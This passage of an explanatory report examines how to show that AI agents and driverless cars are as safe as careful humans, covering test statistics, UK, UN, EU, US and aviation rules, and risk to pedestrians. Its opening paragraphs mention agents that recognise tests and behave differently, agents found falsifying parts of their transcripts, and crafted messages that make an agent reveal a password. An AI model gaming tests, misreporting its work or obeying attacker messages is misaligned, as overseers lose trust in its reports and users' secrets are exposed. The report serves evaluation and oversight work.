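3 / (*n* × (1 − *g*))

If the agent recognises 90% of the tests (*g* = 90%), 10,000 clean tasks count as 1,000, and the upper bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, a clean record sets no upper bound. Evaluators rarely know *g*, so they usually can't apply this correction.

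An agent that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, if it treats the test as fictional and takes risks it wouldn't take elsewhere. AISI says its evidence on this is mixed and that it can't yet be certain when its agents were treating the situation as real.

*Evaluation Cards* asks evaluators to control for test recognition. The more direct remedy is to audit a random sample of real work, so that the agent has no separate test to recognise. This requires reliable records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale, so auditors should check the results of the work as well as the agent's log. Even a perfect audit can't rule out misbehaviour that starts only under conditions that haven't yet arisen.

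Deliberate attacks need separate evidence. Levy and Perl exclude attacks from their certificate, and Levy and Katz argue that a widely deployed system is more likely to meet random disturbances than inputs crafted by an attacker. That is reasonable for a camera with a scratched lens, but an agent that reads emails from strangers will meet attackers regularly. If one message in a million would make the agent reveal a password, ordinary correspondence might rarely trigger the fault, but an attacker who finds such a message can send it to every copy of the agent on the same day.

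People fall for fraud too, so a company could send the same fraudulent messages to its staff and its agents and compare the results. This would measure resistance only to those messages, but real attackers change their methods when one stops working. A better test would give skilled attackers a fixed number of hours against each group and let them adapt. The company would then measure exposure in hours of attack and report the rate of successful attacks separately from the rate of accidents.

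### Starting with one job

The comparison is most practical when the agent does one narrow job. A company could randomly assign refund requests to its staff or an agent, give both the same permissions, and have reviewers grade the results without knowing whether a person or the agent handled each request. If both groups make a costly error in 1% of cases, ruling out that the agent's error rate is 10% higher than the staff's would take about 122,000 requests per group, which a large retailer could collect fairly quickly.

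The result would apply to refunds and to that version of the agent. It would be much weaker evidence about rare disasters. Even if the agent handled all 122,000 requests without a serious incident, the upper bound on its incident rate would be about 1 in 40,000, which is about 25 times the one-per-million rate assumed for employees.

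## What do regulators require, and why is there still no agreed standard?

Legislators increasingly say that driverless cars should match a careful and competent human driver. They seldom say how much harm such a driver causes, or how close the match has to be. Aviation regulators, by contrast, have a numerical limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

| Rules | Human standard | Number attached | Evidence demanded |
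|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and draft principles | Careful and competent drivers | None | Tests of driving behaviour, then yearly monitoring |
| UN rules of June 2026 | A competent and careful driver | None | Safety management system, safety case, testing, monitoring |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Comparable existing transport | One death per 10 million hours, as an indication | Audits, tests and reports from service |
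| US federal rules | None | None | Self-certification of the vehicle, then crash reports |
| California | None | None | Manufacturer's certification that its tests show the cars are safe, then crash reports |
| EU AI Act | None | None (developers choose thresholds) | Risk management, testing and documentation |
| Aviation | None | One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | Engineering analysis, tests and a controlled development process |

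### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK Act requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer with the vehicles than without them. The government published its draft principles in June 2026, and CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September as the closing date for comments. According to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, by the industry association techUK, officials still have to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final version.

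*Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation paper on the draft, states that any human data used for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the traffic rules. This benchmark is demanding and close to the competent driver discussed earlier, but the department doesn't give a crash rate for such drivers. It rejected a higher standard, partly because nobody had defined one and partly because it expected extra requirements to delay the benefits.

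Opinion on the standard has been divided for years. When an earlier government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. People in the department's public workshops liked the standard more once they understood that it was higher than how the average driver drives, but they often found the phrase ambiguous.

The draft defines the standard by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and sets no crash rate. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This follows only if the tests include the rare situations that cause serious crashes. Goodall's attentive "model driver" has about 13.5 crashes per million miles, most of them minor. A car that crashed ten times as often would have an 87% chance of completing a 1,000-mile test without a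 crash. An examiner might notice it braking late, but would probably miss a fault that appears only in unusual conditions.

The department gives several reasons for not setting a numerical target. Early fleets will be too small for statistically significant results, local crash records are unreliable in places, and crash counts arrive too late to help with the initial authorisation. The first reason holds for deaths. Britain has about 1,600 road deaths a year over roughly 330 billion vehicle miles, less than half the US rate per mile. By the rule of three, showing that a fleet matches the British rate would take about 620 million miles without a death. A pilot fleet of 200 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 62 years to cover that distance.

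The reasons are weaker for serious injuries. About 30,000 people a year are killed or seriously injured on British roads, so the same fleet could reach the minimum distance in just over three years if it killed or seriously injured nobody. The Act also requires a yearly assessment of vehicles in service. Ministers could set a numerical target for that assessment without requiring companies to meet it before launch.

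### A UN standard that manufacturers interpret

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems in two matching texts, one for each of two international agreements. Under one agreement, countries accept each other's vehicle approvals (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Officials expect its version to take effect in January 2027. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the other agreement. They voted for its version (session records in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), but each country has to put it into effect through its own rule-making.

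Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says that manufacturers must use a safety case, the structured argument described earlier, to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the rules include a shared method for validating the vehicles. However, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft rules relied on assurance about the manufacturer's safety work and stated no explicit performance metric, such as a crash limit.

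A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose which human driver to compare their systems with. It describes the competent and careful driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no approach would be presumed better than another. One company could therefore compare its cars with a simulated attentive driver in emergencies, while another used the crash rate of unimpaired drivers. Both comparisons could be useful, but the results wouldn't show which company's cars were safer.

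UN rules have defined a competent driver numerically before, but only for particular emergencies. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 kilometres per hour, the driver's own car travels about 19 metres in that time. Testers can use a model like this to clearly pass or fail a system on one manoeuvre, but it doesn't set a limit on harm per mile, and neither does Waymo's NIEON model.

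### The EU's indicative number

EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, comes closest to a numerical limit for driverless cars. It suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per 10 million hours, based on accident data for existing vehicles. The figure isn't binding, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the system poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

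The EU's suggested figure is fairly strict. At 25 miles per hour, the 2013 US death rate is about 2.7 per 10 million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet meets the EU figure would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at that speed. Waymo would need nearly four years to drive that far at its recent pace. It has driven 271.3 million miles, or about 11 million hours at the same speed, with two deaths in crashes that other drivers appear to have started. If both count, the upper confidence bound on its death rate is nearly six times the EU figure. The result could depend on whether a manufacturer must count deaths that its car didn't cause.

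Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU rules. Levy and Perl criticise the Act for not setting a numerical level of acceptable risk. It requires developers of high-risk systems to test against probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance, but the developers choose the thresholds. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

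### US reporting without a safety threshold

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards for equipment such as brakes and lights. Those standards don't cover how well software drives. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, investigates possible defects and can order a recall, so it mostly acts after a vehicle is on the road.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order serves the same purpose. It covers crashes in which the automation was on at some point in the preceding 30 seconds, including some in which a person had already taken over. IIHS explains that the agency designed the resulting database mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, although it is also the only national source for comparing automated vehicles' crashes with those of human drivers.

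California requires permits to test and deploy autonomous vehicles. For deployment, the state has relied on the manufacturer to certify that its tests show the vehicles are safe. The state has long collected mileage from companies testing on public roads, but much of that driving was done with a trained person on board. Officials can restrict a permit after problems appear, as they did with Waymo's freeway driving. California therefore has more control than the federal government, but it doesn't set a statistical standard for safety.

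### What aviation's limit does

Aviation regulators based their limit on past accidents. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure. Dividing the system-related rate equally among them gives

(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000

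The limit therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure. For all the systems on an aircraft together, the implied limit is one catastrophic failure per 10 million hours. The EU suggests the same number for automated vehicles, but it counts deaths rather than failures, and one aircraft accident can kill hundreds of people.

Engineers show compliance by analysing how parts can fail, adding backups and testing them. Nobody flies for billions of hours to prove it, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. For software, regulators require a strictly documented development process but not a measured failure probability. Aviation shows that an authority can set a numerical target, but it doesn't solve the problem of testing a neural network whose behaviour engineers can't fully analyse.

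Levy and Perl cite a claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under this process. Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software worked as specified. The specification was dangerous because it let the software push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly in response to one faulty sensor.

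### Why driverless cars have no equivalent

Regulators have no agreed threshold to compare a crash rate with, even for Waymo, whose mileage is known. Missing mileage therefore doesn't explain the lack of a standard, though it does make other operators hard to judge. A regulator could also require operators to report mileage as a condition of a permit.

Autonomous systems and human drivers are hard to compare on minor crashes because around half of all US crashes are never reported to the police. The two San Francisco benchmarks described earlier differ by a factor of five. The British department has found problems in some police forces' data, though it doubts that they noticeably affect national trends. Deaths are much better recorded, so poor records are a weaker reason for not setting a limit on deaths.

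Developers also change their systems before they can gather much evidence about deaths. But Waymo drives enough miles in two weeks to show an injury rate 80% lower than that of human drivers, so frequent updates can't explain why regulators haven't set a standard for common harms.

Developers' control of the data is a more serious problem, because outsiders often can't check a favourable result. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the federal crash descriptions had passages blacked out. They also cite NHTSA's 2024 settlement with Cruise, which had failed to fully report the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. A company with a bad record has a strong reason not to report honestly, even if most companies do.

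There is still no agreed standard probably mainly because nobody has accepted responsibility for setting a margin. The UN leaves much of the interpretation to manufacturers, and the EU offers a number that manufacturers can replace. UK ministers have the authority to set a standard, but they chose "equivalent" without saying how much worse a vehicle could be and still qualify. A test with a 10% margin would need about 680 expected crashes if the vehicles were exactly as safe as competent drivers. Even at the rate of deaths and serious injuries for all British drivers, reaching that number would take about 7.5 billion miles.

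Some of this reluctance is understandable. A 10% margin would mean officially accepting up to 10% more deaths than competent people cause, and a minister would have to defend that figure after a crash. techUK supports principles based on behaviour instead of numerical targets, and says regulators should apply them flexibly. Flexibility is useful while the technology is changing, but it makes it harder for the public to tell when a company has failed.

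### When the average improves but some people are less safe

More data wouldn't settle who may be exposed to additional risk. In 2017, a German government ethics commission said that authorities should license automated driving only if it promises to cause less harm overall than human driving. It called this a "positive balance of risks", now usually shortened to "positive risk balance". It also said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who aren't involved, so it didn't consider less total harm sufficient.

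In an invented example, human drivers seriously injure 700 car occupants and 300 pedestrians, while a driverless fleet covering the same distance seriously injures 350 occupants and 360 pedestrians. Total injuries fall by 29% because occupant injuries halve, but injuries to pedestrians, who never chose to use the cars, rise by 20%.

Injuries in a neighbourhood can rise even if robotaxis are safer per mile than human drivers. Suppose human drivers injure 200 people there over 100 million miles. Robotaxis then add 30 million miles without replacing any human driving, and injure people at half the human rate. That adds 30 injuries, for a total of 230, 15% more than before.

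Koopman has long argued, including in work with the law professor William Widen, that positive risk balance is not a sufficient test. He argues that developers must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and that their vehicles must not drive in ways that would be negligent for a human driver. In his view, a company whose vehicle runs a red light and hits somebody shouldn't be able to excuse it with a good fleet average, just as a human driver can't escape responsibility by pointing to years of careful driving.

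The counterargument is that removing the fleet may kill more people than its strange errors do. GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often Than Human* (2026), a statement from the association of US state highway safety offices, says that officials should judge the technology on consistent data from millions of miles and warns against overreacting to a single incident. This is a persuasive argument against banning a fleet because of one crash, but a less persuasive reason to tolerate a recurring fault that the operator could fix.

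Regulators can combine these positions by using aggregate risk to decide whether a fleet may operate, while still requiring repairs, compensation or penalties when a car drives negligently. The British draft allows something similar, because officials could use its behavioural principles to judge a particular collision. Under the draft, vehicles should also avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group of road users.

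That phrase leaves open whether a group's share of the harm may rise while its rate of harm falls. If a fleet cuts occupant injuries by 80% and pedestrian injuries by 20%, pedestrians make up a larger share of the victims, but both groups are safer. Treating this as a violation would deny pedestrians a benefit. A clearer rule would require that no group's rate of harm rise by more than a stated margin. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, object that another principle, which only requires vehicles to "be considerate around" vulnerable people, is weaker than the overall standard.

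Showing that each group is protected separately requires much more evidence. Teoh and colleagues found one Waymo crash with a pedestrian where human drivers would have had about four. The rate ratio is 0.24, but its interval runs from 0.03 to 1.69, so the data can't rule out a higher risk for pedestrians. The British department cites Waymo's own result of 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes over a slightly longer distance. There is no sign so far that Waymo's cars shift risk onto pedestrians, but the independent evidence is limited.

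At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, showing an 80% lower rate of pedestrian crashes would take about 75 million miles of driving. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, ruling out a 10% increase would take about 8 billion miles. A regulator assessing a small fleet would have to accept a wider margin for each group of road users at first, or rely partly on staged tests with dummies.

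### Deploying cars before they are much safer than people

The other dispute about values is how safe an autonomous car should be before the public has to share the road with it. Kalra and Groves's 2017 study for RAND compared policies that introduced the cars when they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

Kalra and Groves modeled how far Americans would drive, how many of those miles driverless cars would take over, and how quickly the cars would improve. They calculated total deaths each year by multiplying the miles people and machines drove by their respective death rates. They repeated this for 500 scenarios because nobody could know the right values in advance. The earliest introduction saved more lives in nearly all scenarios in the short run, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and in every scenario in the long run, often more than half a million.

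A simplified example shows how waiting for safer driverless cars can lead to more deaths. Suppose human driving kills 36,000 people a year, and driverless cars take over a tenth of all driving for ten years. Over that time, they improve steadily from 10% to 90% safer than human drivers. At an average of 50% safer, they save 1,800 lives a year, or 18,000 in total. A country that waits until the cars are 90% safer saves none of those lives.

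The answer changes if the regulator has misjudged how safe the cars are. As Koopman and Wagner pointed out, the model treats the cars' safety as known at launch. In the simplified example, cars that are actually 10% more dangerous than people would cause 360 extra deaths a year until somebody withdrew them. That is much less than the possible benefit, so uncertainty alone isn't enough to reject early introduction. But the argument for early introduction depends on noticing the mistake, which could take years if regulators count only deaths.

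A public backlash could do more damage. If the cars eventually did half of all driving with 90% fewer deaths, they would save 16,200 lives a year. A badly judged early launch that delayed this by more than about 13 months would outweigh the 18,000 lives saved in the first ten years. Teoh and colleagues say that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the Uber and Cruise programmes. But Waymo kept expanding, so those cases are better evidence of danger to one company than to the whole technology.

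Early introduction also raises the question of consent, because pedestrians can't opt out of meeting a robotaxi the way passengers can choose not to ride in one. The expected number of lives saved is a strong argument for a limited launch, particularly if the operator has to share its data and stop when a fault appears, but it doesn't justify expanding before anyone can check the results. The dispute is now less pressing for Waymo because its injury record is already close to the study's stricter thresholds, but it still matters for newer companies and for evidence about deaths.

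### The records IIHS wants

In July 2026, Teoh and colleagues proposed changes to the federal crash data so that outsiders could check each operator quickly:

- Operators would report mileage by month and location, separating driverless from supervised driving.
- NHTSA would keep one record per crash, or at least mark the most complete one.
- Each record would say who or what was driving immediately before the impact, and distinguish a remote driver from a remote assistant.
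- Operators would use the injury and crash categories found in other national databases, with standard codes for common damage.
- NHTSA would limit redactions and stop operators from blacking out a whole description.

They also want states to record the coordinates of human crashes consistently, which would make it easier to match the two records by location.

Monthly mileage would make the largest difference. At Waymo's recent pace and injury-crash rate, we would expect about 11 or 12 injury crashes a month. If a software update doubled the rate, the chance of 18 or more the next month would be roughly 88%, compared with about 5% if nothing had changed. Without mileage, an analyst couldn't tell whether a jump in crashes came from a worse system or a larger fleet. The proposals don't include independent checks of the mileage, though, so a regulator would still need the power to inspect an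 operator's logs.

NHTSA isn't known to have adopted the IIHS proposals since July. It asked for views on the draft UN rules, and on how they might relate to future US action, in its *Notice and Request for Comment*. The UN working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs. techUK expects the UK to consult on the rest of its regulatory framework around the turn of the year.
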